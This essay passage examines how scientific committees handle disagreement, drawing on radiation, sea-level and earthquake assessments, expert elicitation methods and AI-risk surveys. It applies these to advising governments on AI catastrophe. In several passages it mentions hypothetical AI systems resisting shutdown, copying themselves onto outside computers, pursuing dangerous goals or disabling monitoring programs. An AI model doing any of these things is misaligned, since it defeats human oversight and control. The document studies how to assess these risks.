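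Minority statements appear to be uncommon. According to the 2005 booklet, which gives no count, most committees eventually issue a unanimous report. In one example of a minority statement, Schachman and Yamamoto (1992), in *Minority Statement*, objected to a report on research integrity because they thought it should have dealt with conflicts of interest and condemned more strongly a government system that listed scientists who were merely under investigation.

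Other bodies restrict dissent more tightly. A federal commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, let only voting members dissent. Its *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)* required them to explain their vote against a specific recommendation in no more than one page, however many members signed. Such a limit keeps a dissent from overshadowing the report, but Radford could not have made his scientific case in a page.

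### Options for a committee divided over misalignment

A committee might have to advise a government on whether misalignment could lead to a catastrophe when some members put the chance far below 1%, others put it above 10%, and months of discussion have changed few minds.

The chair could try to narrow the question to whether current AI systems resist shutdown in tests and whether existing safeguards stop them. Sceptics and worried members could examine the same evidence and would probably sign the same findings. However, under the National Academies' principles, every sponsor must agree to a substantial change to a project, and a sponsor worried about future systems may refuse. Even if every sponsor agrees, readers may mistake the lack of findings on future systems for reassurance.

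The committee could ask a conditional question, such as which safeguards would still work if an AI system could copy itself onto outside computers. A sceptic can answer that without accepting that such a system is likely.

A committee could instead report a range, but a range for AI risk would be worse than the one in BEIR III. The radiation curves all had to fit some of the same evidence on high doses, whereas there have been no AI catastrophes to constrain estimates of AI risk. In the study that paired sceptics with worried participants, the median estimates at the end were 0.12% and 20%, so a committee with similar members might report a range of about 0.1% to 20%. The ends of that range would mostly reflect who was on the committee, and replacing one member could move them a long way. Rossi's worry applies here too, since a cautious official could quote the top figure and a relaxed one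 the bottom.

The chair might instead ask each side to set out its model and state every assumption. Suppose all the members accept that AI will become far more capable than people. A catastrophe would still require AI systems to develop dangerous goals, people to fail to correct them, and the systems to overcome human resistance. A worried member who gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, gets about 22% for the whole sequence. A sceptic who gives each step 10% gets 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how sixfold disagreements about single steps can multiply into a two-hundredfold disagreement about the total. The committee can then look for evidence on each step, which is much easier than arguing about the total.

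Multiplying the steps of one story biases the answer low if a catastrophe could also happen in other ways, and it can give false precision to steps that nobody knows how to estimate. Each side should therefore write its own model, and the other side should confirm that the description is fair before criticising it. Nearly all of the BEIR III committee managed to agree on that much. Each published model could also show which policies make sense under it, leaving the government to decide how cautious to be, as Handler's letter did. Of all the chair's options, this one is the most useful to a government when the disagreement is real and the evidence is poor.

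Minority statements would still be useful for members who reject the models altogether. A sceptic may think it a mistake to talk about an AI system's "goals" at all, and could not express that objection by giving a probability for the second or third step. Short comments on numbered passages, as in the energy study, would show exactly where members disagree, and should appear on the same page as the text they dispute. A longer dissent can also reveal how a committee reached its conclusions in private. For example, almost everything in BEIR III about the subcommittee's vote and lack of debate comes from Radford.

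*Minority Reports Registering Dissent in Science* argues for publishing dissents whenever a group has no consensus. The UN's scientific panel on AI uses the looser term "broad consensus". The main danger of publishing dissents is that an unreviewed prediction of human extinction, or an unreviewed dismissal of the whole subject, could get more attention than the report. Outside experts could check dissents for factual errors without being able to block them.

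Publishing nothing makes sense only if the members can't agree on a fair description of their dispute. The Academy came close to publishing nothing when it withdrew the first version of BEIR III. The EPA then waited 14 months for a replacement, while copies of the withdrawn text were already circulating. If an AI committee published nothing, its deliberations would stay private, and a government would learn only that the experts disagreed, which it already knew. The National Academies could still hold a public workshop to put the arguments on record. Under their guidelines, workshop proceedings attribute each view to the person who expressed it and claim no consensus.

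## Does insisting on consensus hide what decision-makers need?

The final version of BEIR III printed three curves because the committee could not agree on one. Most committees work towards a single text that everyone can sign. Some philosophers and scientists argue that this serves governments poorly, because a signed text can hide disagreement and committees tend to drop whatever they can't agree on, even when it matters most to the decision.

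### The case against consensus

Committee members can approve a statement without believing it. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, studies a group of scientists who had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They had to weigh reaching agreement against accurately reporting how much they disagreed. Experts in this position often "jointly accept" a view, which means they let it stand as the group's position whatever each of them thinks. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two motives Beatty considers. Experts may think the public is better off hearing one voice, much as some parents hide their arguments from their children. They may also fear that open disagreement would make people doubt their competence, especially if they have no past successes to point to. Experts on AI catastrophe have no such successes, so they have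 more reason than most to hide their differences.

Even the word "consensus" can mislead. According to Beatty in *Consensus*, at the IPCC it means that nobody openly objects. A member who thinks a sentence is much too weak may let it pass, and readers can't tell that member from one who fully agrees.

When somebody objects, the easiest way to restore agreement is to cut the disputed passage or make it vague. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argue that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus drew attention to the expected outcome, so policy-makers fixed on the published estimate and paid too little attention to more extreme possibilities. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints their historical example, the ozone layer. From 1974 scientists projected ozone loss with models that omitted certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had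 dismissed. A few worried about the omission, but official assessments played it down until 1985, when researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which the missing reactions turned out to explain.

These drawbacks might be acceptable if consensus were a reliable sign of truth. The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that it is, and in *Consensus in Science* (2001) she points to many cases in which science progressed without it. As Miller explains in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Solomon proposes that scientists divide their support among theories in proportion to each theory's empirical success. By that standard, full agreement is justified only when one theory has all the successes, which is rare, and no theory about the behaviour of future AI systems comes close.

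In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, who has served on several advisory committees, proposes "plural and conditional" advice as an alternative to consensus. A committee would set out each reasonable interpretation and the assumptions behind it. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, so an official who read only one might have thought the answer was well established. But the studies' results differed by orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

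### The sea-level range of 2007

The IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* included a table of how far the sea might rise by the 2090s. The figures ran from 18 cm, the low end for the lowest emissions, to 59 cm, the high end for the highest emissions. The column was headed "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

Ice sheets lose ice by melting and by sliding into the sea, and the sliding can speed up. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it accelerated. Ice-sheet models could not reproduce this. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres, though even a fast collapse would take centuries.

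The IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing at its 1993 to 2003 rate, which added about 3 cm to a central estimate of 40 cm of sea-level rise for the highest emissions. Most of the 40 cm came from ocean water expanding as it warms. In the text, the IPCC warned that the top of the range would rise by another 10 to 20 cm if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that it could not exclude larger values or give an upper bound.

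Many journalists overlooked the warning. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf complained on RealClimate (2007) that some articles reported a cut in the IPCC's highest projection, from 88 cm in its 2001 report to 59 cm. But the 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, ran to 2100 instead of about 2095, and used a wider confidence interval. Adjusting for all three lowers the 2001 figure to about 62 cm, so the projection had hardly changed, while scientists had become less certain about the ice. Rahmstorf belonged to the German delegation, which had proposed taking the ice-flow assumption out of the table and discussing it separately. The proposal found no support, partly because the authors said they couldn't recalculate the numbers quickly.

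A letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called the criticism by Oppenheimer and colleagues misleading and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied in *Response* that readers notice numbers but often ignore the qualifications, and that people frequently cited the 59 cm figure without any. The newspaper coverage supports their reply.

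The IPCC's authors openly wrote that they had no consensus on how large the effect of faster ice flow would be, so it would be wrong to conclude that they faked agreement. None of the people involved whom O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed for *The rapid disintegration of projections* mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The trouble was that the IPCC's authors put this admission in the text and kept the table for quantities they could model. Other IPCC teams had published wide ranges despite limited agreement, for example on how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, also wanted the full range of plausible outcomes, although she is a critic of the IPCC who thought its 2001 report overconfident.

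The omission did not mislead everyone. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) think some planners may have relied on the table alone, but a 2009 British assessment developed its own high-end scenario for contingency planning.

In its 2013 report, the IPCC warned beside the table that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a metre to sea-level rise. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the 2013 figures without an IPCC author to help interpret them. Four tried to allow for the extra rise from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as the reason. All five also misread the probability that the IPCC's authors intended for the main range.

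The 2021 report went further and showed the disagreement in the projections. It calculated four probability distributions, each based on a different way of estimating ice loss. At each percentile, it gave a range from the lowest estimate to the highest, so a wide range means that the methods disagree. A narrower set of ranges covers only the two methods rated medium confidence. The wider set adds a survey of experts' judgements and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. The summary also warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions, as RealClimate reported.

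Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2021 report, expect the new format to help planners, but it is too recent for there to be much evidence. Showing the extremes doesn't always make people more alarmed. After the 2021 report, the US government lowered its highest planning scenario for 2100 from 2.5 metres to 2 metres.

### What agreement is good for

Agreement can be strong evidence. Suppose 15 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority will be right more often than any one of them, in this case about 79% of the time. But as Miller notes, it is hard to know when the theorem's conditions hold. Fifteen members who have read the same papers and argued in the same room aren't independent. And if each member is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more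 likely to be wrong.

Agreement is therefore the strongest evidence when the people who agree started with different views and have little else in common. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, based on several kinds of study that tobacco companies had all paid for. The variety of evidence would not make up for the funders' shared interest in the result. By the same reasoning, agreement between AI companies' employees and the companies' critics would be stronger evidence than agreement within either group.

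It would be impressive if a committee of AI sceptics and people worried about AI came to agree, because two months of structured argument hardly changed the views of similar people. But the members might only have found a sentence vague enough for both sides to sign. Readers can't tell which happened unless they know what the members thought before and after.

A second defence of consensus is that interested parties exploit open division. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, describes how critics attack the IPCC's consensus to weaken its authority, and an AI company fighting regulation could similarly quote a committee's sceptics. But demanding unanimity makes this tactic more effective, because a single dissenter can then discredit the whole report. Beatty and Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation,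 and that a minority that others must take seriously improves that deliberation.

Stirling thinks single verdicts are the easiest to manipulate. In 2003 he took part in a British review of genetically modified crops that reported its members' divergent views. He found that supporters and opponents worked together better because neither side had to win. The review's minutes also recorded covert attempts to damage his career. Publishing disagreement may have helped to expose this political pressure, though it did not prevent it. This is one participant's account. He also reports that Britain has not repeated the approach.

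Officials also need something to act on. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) argues that consensus gives policy a stable foundation, and that without it governments may keep scrapping and rewriting their AI rules. Civil servants raised a similar objection when Stirling mapped experts' conflicting views on genetically modified crops, telling him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them.

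Stirling's best example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' disagreements and still sets an interest rate. It can do both because its members decide the rate by vote. An academy's committee only advises, so if it reports a split, an official has to make the choice and needs to know what that choice depends on.

### One committee, two answers

Suppose half of a committee puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other half at 30%. The catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 10 units would certainly prevent it. The safeguard's average saving is 100 units multiplied by the probability of catastrophe, so it is worth buying if that probability is above 10%.

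The simplest way to combine the estimates is to average them, which gives 15.5%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The two halves' odds are 1/99, or about 0.0101, and 30/70, or about 0.4286. The square root of their product is about 0.0658, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.0658/1.0658, or about 6.2%.

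| Estimate | Probability | Average loss prevented | Buy at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical half | 1% | 1 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.2% | 6.2 | No |
| Simple average | 15.5% | 15.5 | Yes |
| Worried half | 30% | 30 | Yes |

The advice changes with the averaging rule, although no member has changed their mind and no one has learned anything new about AI.

Both rules are defensible. The simple average is correct if one half is right and the official thinks each half is equally likely to be the right one. The geometric mean has the advantage that when new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the combined odds also change by that factor. But it gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the simple average would barely move, to 15.0%, while the geometric mean would fall to about 0.7%.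 Formal methods of combining judgements can weight members by their track records, where those exist.

A committee that wanted to avoid the argument could write that the risk is "low but not negligible". Every member could sign this, because the phrase fits 1% and 15.5% about equally well, and some would apply it to 30%. Standardized terms might not help, since "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale covers any probability below about a third. The official could not use this unanimous report to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

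A single number also leaves out how much settling the dispute would be worth. Suppose the official gives each half an equal chance of being right. Buying the safeguard now costs 10. If research could first reveal who was right, the official would pay 10 if the worried half was right and accept an average loss of 1 if the sceptics were. The average would be 5.5 instead of 10, so the research would be worth up to 4.5. An official who saw only "15.5%" could not work this out. In practice the research would be worth less, because few findings in the next several years are likely to settle the question completely.

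### What a report on AI should disclose

An AI committee could ask each member to write down estimates and reasons privately before the first discussion, and again at the end. The report would print both sets without names. If members' estimates started at 1% and 30% and ended close together after they examined the same tests, readers could give their agreement some weight. If the private estimates were still at 1% and 30%, readers would know that members still disagreed despite the agreed wording. The committee should present these numbers alongside surveys of the wider field, because the range of its estimates depends on who its members are.

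The report should also state whether its "consensus" means a vote, private agreement or the absence of objections. If it gives a combined probability, it should name the averaging rule and state whether another reasonable rule would change the advice. The table with the main estimate should also list anything the committee left out because members couldn't agree on it, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. The history of the 59 cm figure suggests that many readers will never see these omissions if they are listed anywhere else.

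Finally, the committee should say which decisions the disagreement affects. In the example, both halves would buy the safeguard if it cost less than 1, and neither would if it cost more than 30. The official needs to know who is right only if the cost is between 1 and 30. A divided committee could therefore unanimously recommend cheap safeguards without pretending to agree about the risk.

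## Can formal elicitation do better than debate in a committee?

Asking committee members to write down their estimates before they talk is a simple kind of expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting probability judgements from experts and recording or combining them. Engineers have long used more elaborate kinds to plan for disasters that are too rare for their probability to be estimated from past cases. Elicitation can go badly wrong, as American regulators learned when they tried to estimate the earthquake risk to nuclear power plants.

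### Two studies of the same earthquakes

In 1886 a major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina. About a century later, the US Geological Survey reconsidered whether another could happen there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, and advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the question. Two groups then estimated the danger at plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Commission, covered 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, covered most of the same ones. Both collected earth scientists' judgements about where earthquakes start and how often, and used them to calculate the yearly probability that shaking at each site would exceed a given strength.

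The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order. But a 1997 National Research Council review found that Livermore's average probabilities were consistently higher, and that the gap reached orders of magnitude. The Commission needed to know whether earthquakes were a serious threat to these plants, and competent people with much the same data had given it two incompatible answers.

Part of the gap came from averaging. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 4,800, roughly twenty times the estimate that four of the five gave, while the median is 1 in 100,000. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) note in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the medians of the two real studies differed much less than their averages.

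One member of Livermore's panel, whom the documents call expert 5, had an especially large effect on the result. The US Department of Energy left this expert's estimates out of a draft standard for its own sites, then put them back. A commenter quoted in DOE (1992) objected that restoring them raised the figure for ground shaking by about 25 to 40%. Keeping the estimates let one person raise the whole result, but removing them after seeing their effect would look like selecting estimates to get a preferred answer.

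Most of the gap came from how the analysts had questioned the experts. Livermore's first investigation found three technical differences between the studies, such as the smallest earthquake each one counted. These explained why the numbers differed, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore identified the problem with the elicitation, and correcting for it reduced the gap to a small factor.

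Budnitz and colleagues describe one way such questioning can fail. Two numbers determine how often earthquakes of each size occur in a region. An expert can give a sensible range for each number separately without noticing that some combinations imply a rate of large earthquakes that the expert would reject. The analysts should have shown experts the implied rates and let them revise their ranges.

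### Representing a disagreement instead of ending it

In 1993 the Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to explain why the two studies differed. The committee instead wrote rules for future studies, because it had concluded that the worst pitfalls were in procedure rather than geology.

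SSHAC's main remedy was more debate. In past studies, experts had spent too little time together challenging each other's reasoning, and some felt that the analysts had fed their answers into a black box. SSHAC wanted the debate to set out every interpretation that the evidence could support and judge how much weight each deserved, rather than end in agreement on one theory.

The rules separate jobs that a scientist on an ordinary committee often does all at once:

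- A proponent argues for one hypothesis.
- A resource expert knows a particular set of data, like the geologist who mapped the nearest fault.
- An evaluator listens to everyone and divides probability among the competing hypotheses.
- An integrator combines the judgements into one distribution and takes responsibility for it.

People may change jobs during a study, as long as everyone knows which job they are doing at the time.

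There are four levels of effort. Budnitz and colleagues illustrate the first three with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. At Level 1, the integrator reads earlier research on the region's earthquakes. At Level 2, the integrator also contacts the scientists behind it, for example to ask one who believes large earthquakes strike every 250 to 500 years how he can tell the past ones were large. If a lot depends on the bridge, the integrator can hold a Level 3 workshop where that scientist defends his claim to his critics. At Level 4, a panel of evaluators judges the arguments, and a facilitator runs the debate and combines the panel's judgements.

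Each evaluator at Level 4 reports what they personally believe and how belief would be spread across the whole informed scientific community. This lets someone like expert 5 hold an unusual view and still report that it is unusual. The facilitator tries to create conditions in which weighting the evaluators equally is fair, but may use unequal weights if equal ones would misrepresent the wider community.

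SSHAC tried parts of this in workshops on ground shaking. The experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one. When SSHAC asked them to divide weight among all the models, their answers were very similar. Having to choose one model had made them look more divided than they were. This approach may help less with AI experts, because the sceptics and worried participants who still disagreed widely after two months of discussion were already stating probabilities rather than picking sides.

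The facilitator has a lot of power under these rules, so SSHAC wanted reviewers to follow a complex study from the start instead of reading a draft at the end. It admitted that this would make the reviewers somewhat less independent.

In its 1997 review, the National Research Council liked the facilitator's role but wasn't sure experts can judge what their whole community thinks. It also found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data justified, and expected only major critical facilities to pay for the full procedure. Budnitz and colleagues had in mind sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since updated the guidance.

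The Council's doubt about judging a whole community would be much more serious for AI. Seismologists who disagree about Charleston still share a good deal of theory and data. For AI catastrophe, someone would first have to decide who belongs to the informed community. Sceptics and worried researchers both have many colleagues who agree with them, so a facilitator who gave either side less weight as an outlier would be settling the dispute by choosing whose views count.

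An academy could adopt the division of jobs more easily. It could invite well-known sceptics and safety researchers as proponents and appoint less committed people as evaluators. The evaluators would need enough technical knowledge to question both sides, and people with that knowledge who haven't already taken a position may be hard to find.

### Giving experts a test

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a way to weight experts by their answers to test questions rather than by anyone's opinion of them. The experts answer these along with the real questions, and only the analysts know the answers to the test questions. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5%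 chance that it is above the high one.

Experts are perfectly calibrated if things happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. Over 20 test questions, such an expert should on average see one true answer fall below their range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being tested. To calculate it, analysts take the observed share *s* and expected share *p* of answers in each of the four places, add up *s* ln(*s*/*p*), multiply the sum by twice the number of questions, and look up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.

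A second score, for information, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower, because anyone can capture the right answer by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and analysts can drop experts whose calibration is very poor.

Suppose three experts take the test and then estimate the chance that the sea will rise by more than a certain amount. The information scores and estimates here are invented:

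| Expert | True answers below / lower part / upper part / above | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 8 / 8 / 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 66.5% | 5% |
| B | 2 / 8 / 8 / 2 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 10% |
| C | 4 / 6 / 5 / 5 | 0.0009 | 2.0 | 0.2% | 40% |

The combined estimate is 18.3% with equal weights and 6.7% with Cooke's weights. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, which might have impressed a committee, but nine of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only about two should have. Cooke's method therefore almost ignores C. This is right only if people who are overconfident on the test questions are also overconfident on the real one.

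Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used structured expert judgement to estimate how much the ice sheets will add to sea level. In 2007 the IPCC had left faster ice flow out of its main table because it had no adequate model of it. More than a decade later, ice-sheet models still had severe limitations, according to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), but experts could still give estimates. Under high emissions, their 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100 was above 2 metres, and Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider scenarios that high. The IPCC included this survey of experts in its wider set of ranges in 2021.

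The experts also judged whether bad outcomes would tend to happen together, such as whether rapid loss in one part of an ice sheet would make it more likely elsewhere. Accounting for these connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%, according to the abstract of *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. A committee on AI would need to ask whether safeguards would tend to fail together. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but up to 10% if whatever defeats one also defeats the other.

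Nobody can check the ice-sheet estimates for 2100 yet, and researchers disagree about how to combine such judgements. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) defends an earlier elicitation against critics who preferred another approach. But glaciologists can at least use measurements of past ice loss to write test questions.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

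In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. They never have to meet, so a famous or forceful person is less likely to sway the others. But they can't cross-examine each other as SSHAC's experts do, and some may move towards the middle of the group's answers without being persuaded by the reasons.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run from September to November 2025, of 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible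 to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and then assuming that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Without new safeguards, the average estimated probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, at 21.5%. For misalignment, it was about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them. Every risk stayed above 5% even with new safeguards.

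These numbers are startling for a five-year period, but the definition of catastrophe probably explains a good part of them. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, but they also counted financial losses of $100 billion or more, a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy" and several other outcomes. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after trials because some risks already cost more than that each year.

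Even losses of $100 billion may not take anything that looks like a disaster. One expert thought that losses from biased AI decisions would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year. At that rate, five years of ordinary unfairness in hiring and lending would reach the threshold if experts added up the losses. Experts gave environmental harm from AI, which includes data centres' energy use, a 12% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards in place, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. That estimate would be hard to explain if they had all been picturing a million deaths.

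The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced much lower estimates, used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their panel broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard estimates of 10% and 1% would be consistent.

The 18 probabilities can't be combined into an overall forecast either. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. If the same events would trigger all of them, the overall chance could be close to the highest of the 18 probabilities, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the overall probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

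Recruitment probably pushed the figures up as well. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other experts came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them. To qualify, people needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who choose such work are likely to think the risks are serious, and they rated the areas in which they specialise. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

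Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. This dropout would bias the answers if experts who found the questions badly framed were more likely to leave. The organisers also pre-filled experts' earlier answers in later rounds. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so stable answers are weak evidence that experts had reconsidered their views and still held them.

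Language models summarised the experts' comments for the next round. Experts could also read the original comments, but many people will read only the summary, and one that leaves out a minority's best argument could shift the panel without anybody noticing. The organisers checked the material themselves, but for a study of misalignment, an academy would do better to have representatives of each side approve the summary of their own arguments.

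"Experts judged" can also suggest more agreement than there was. Saeri and colleagues set no test of consensus for the severity ratings and report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. The published figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, as expert 5's did at Livermore. The panel agreed more about responsibility. Across nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing them. An academy could use that finding without accepting any of the probability estimates.

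### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

Forecasts about the next few years can be checked, and some from the 2022 tournament now have been. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

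| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists' success in forecasting AI progress is not enough reason to trust them on AI catastrophe. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the specialists were further off. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists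 generally expect technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group's median was more accurate than individuals by about one standard deviation, although even it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is decent evidence for collecting separate estimates from a committee's members, and for asking members who expect a break in a trend to explain why.

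The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so giving them extra weight would not have settled the argument about extinction.

### Test questions for an event that has never happened

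Waiting to see what happens is a weak test of AI catastrophe forecasts. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance at 0.1% and another at 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% if the first is right and 90% if the second is. Someone who began with even odds between them would then favour the first by only about 1.09 to 1. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late for the advice to matter.

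Test questions therefore have to be about something nearer. Sea-level researchers face the same difficulty. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that it can be hard to calibrate experts against known data when the phenomenon is poorly understood and nobody has observed it.

For AI, unpublished test results would come closest to what Cooke's method needs. Before releasing its results, a government institute that had just tested a new model could ask committee members how often the model disabled a monitoring program, or how often a safeguard stopped it. The answers would already exist, but members couldn't look them up. While the committee was working, it could add forecasting questions about the next year's test scores and reported incidents.

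The questions would have to favor different outlooks. Anyone who was optimistic about AI in 2022 would have done well on all four questions in the table above, whether or not they understood why AI was improving, so the four questions amount to much less than four independent tests. A better set would include questions about abilities that improved slowly and safeguards that worked better than expected, so that neither optimism nor pessimism would be enough to score well.

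People who are good at predicting next year's AI models may be little better than others at judging whether humanity could resist a hostile AI system. The tournament's near-zero correlations give some reason to suspect this, but 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, are too few to rule out a useful connection. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

Until there is better evidence, a committee could use Cooke's weights for the parts of its task that resemble the test questions, such as estimating how capable AI will be in two years or how often a known safeguard will fail. For later steps, such as judging whether people could regain control of a system far more capable than they are, the weights would make the answer look more scientific than it is, so the committee would do better to keep its members' estimates separate.

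The test would still be useful to members as feedback. Scientists have often been overconfident even about physical constants such as the speed of light. A member whose ranges miss the correct answer on nine of 20 questions can use wider ranges when estimating anything about catastrophe.

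## How have academies used experts who work for the industry being judged?

The people who know most about unpublished tests of AI systems, including which safeguards failed, usually work for the companies that built the systems. A committee that excludes them may misunderstand the technology, but if it includes them, readers may distrust its report because these members' pay depends on the industry they are judging. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that alleged conflicts of interest can undermine even a fully competent panel.

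In 1970 a National Academies committee on the health effects of lead came under scrutiny because several members worked for companies that made lead additives. By 1998 about a quarter of the Academies' committee members worked for industry, according to *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017).

### What the National Academies allow now

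The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) allows people with firm views to join a committee if new evidence could still change their minds, but it normally excludes anyone with a financial conflict of interest, however open-minded they are.

A conflict exists if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect the finances of the member, the member's partner or dependent child, or an organisation to which the member has a current tie. Such ties include a job, paid advice, a seat on the board and work as an expert witness. Research funding also counts, unless the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication. The Academies ignore diversified funds and any asset worth less than $15,000, but they count pay of any amount. A study of loss of control could easily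 lead to new rules for AI developers, so a developer's current employees would almost certainly be ineligible.

The Academies can make an exception if a conflict is "unavoidable", meaning that they have failed to find anyone else who has the specific expertise, is available and has no conflict. They must disclose the conflict when they form the committee and again in the report. Whether a conflict is unavoidable depends largely on how narrowly they define the expertise. A former employee or a government tester might do if they want someone who understands how companies train frontier AI, but only people with a conflict will qualify if they want someone who helped to train the newest system.

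Members must also disclose some ties that don't disqualify them. These include jobs and paid advisory work that ended within the past five years, unpaid advice to companies, and ties to any organisation that has taken a public position on a central issue. Members must also disclose their own public statements on such issues. An employee of an AI safety charity could therefore serve on the committee, but readers would know about the job.

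### The crops study

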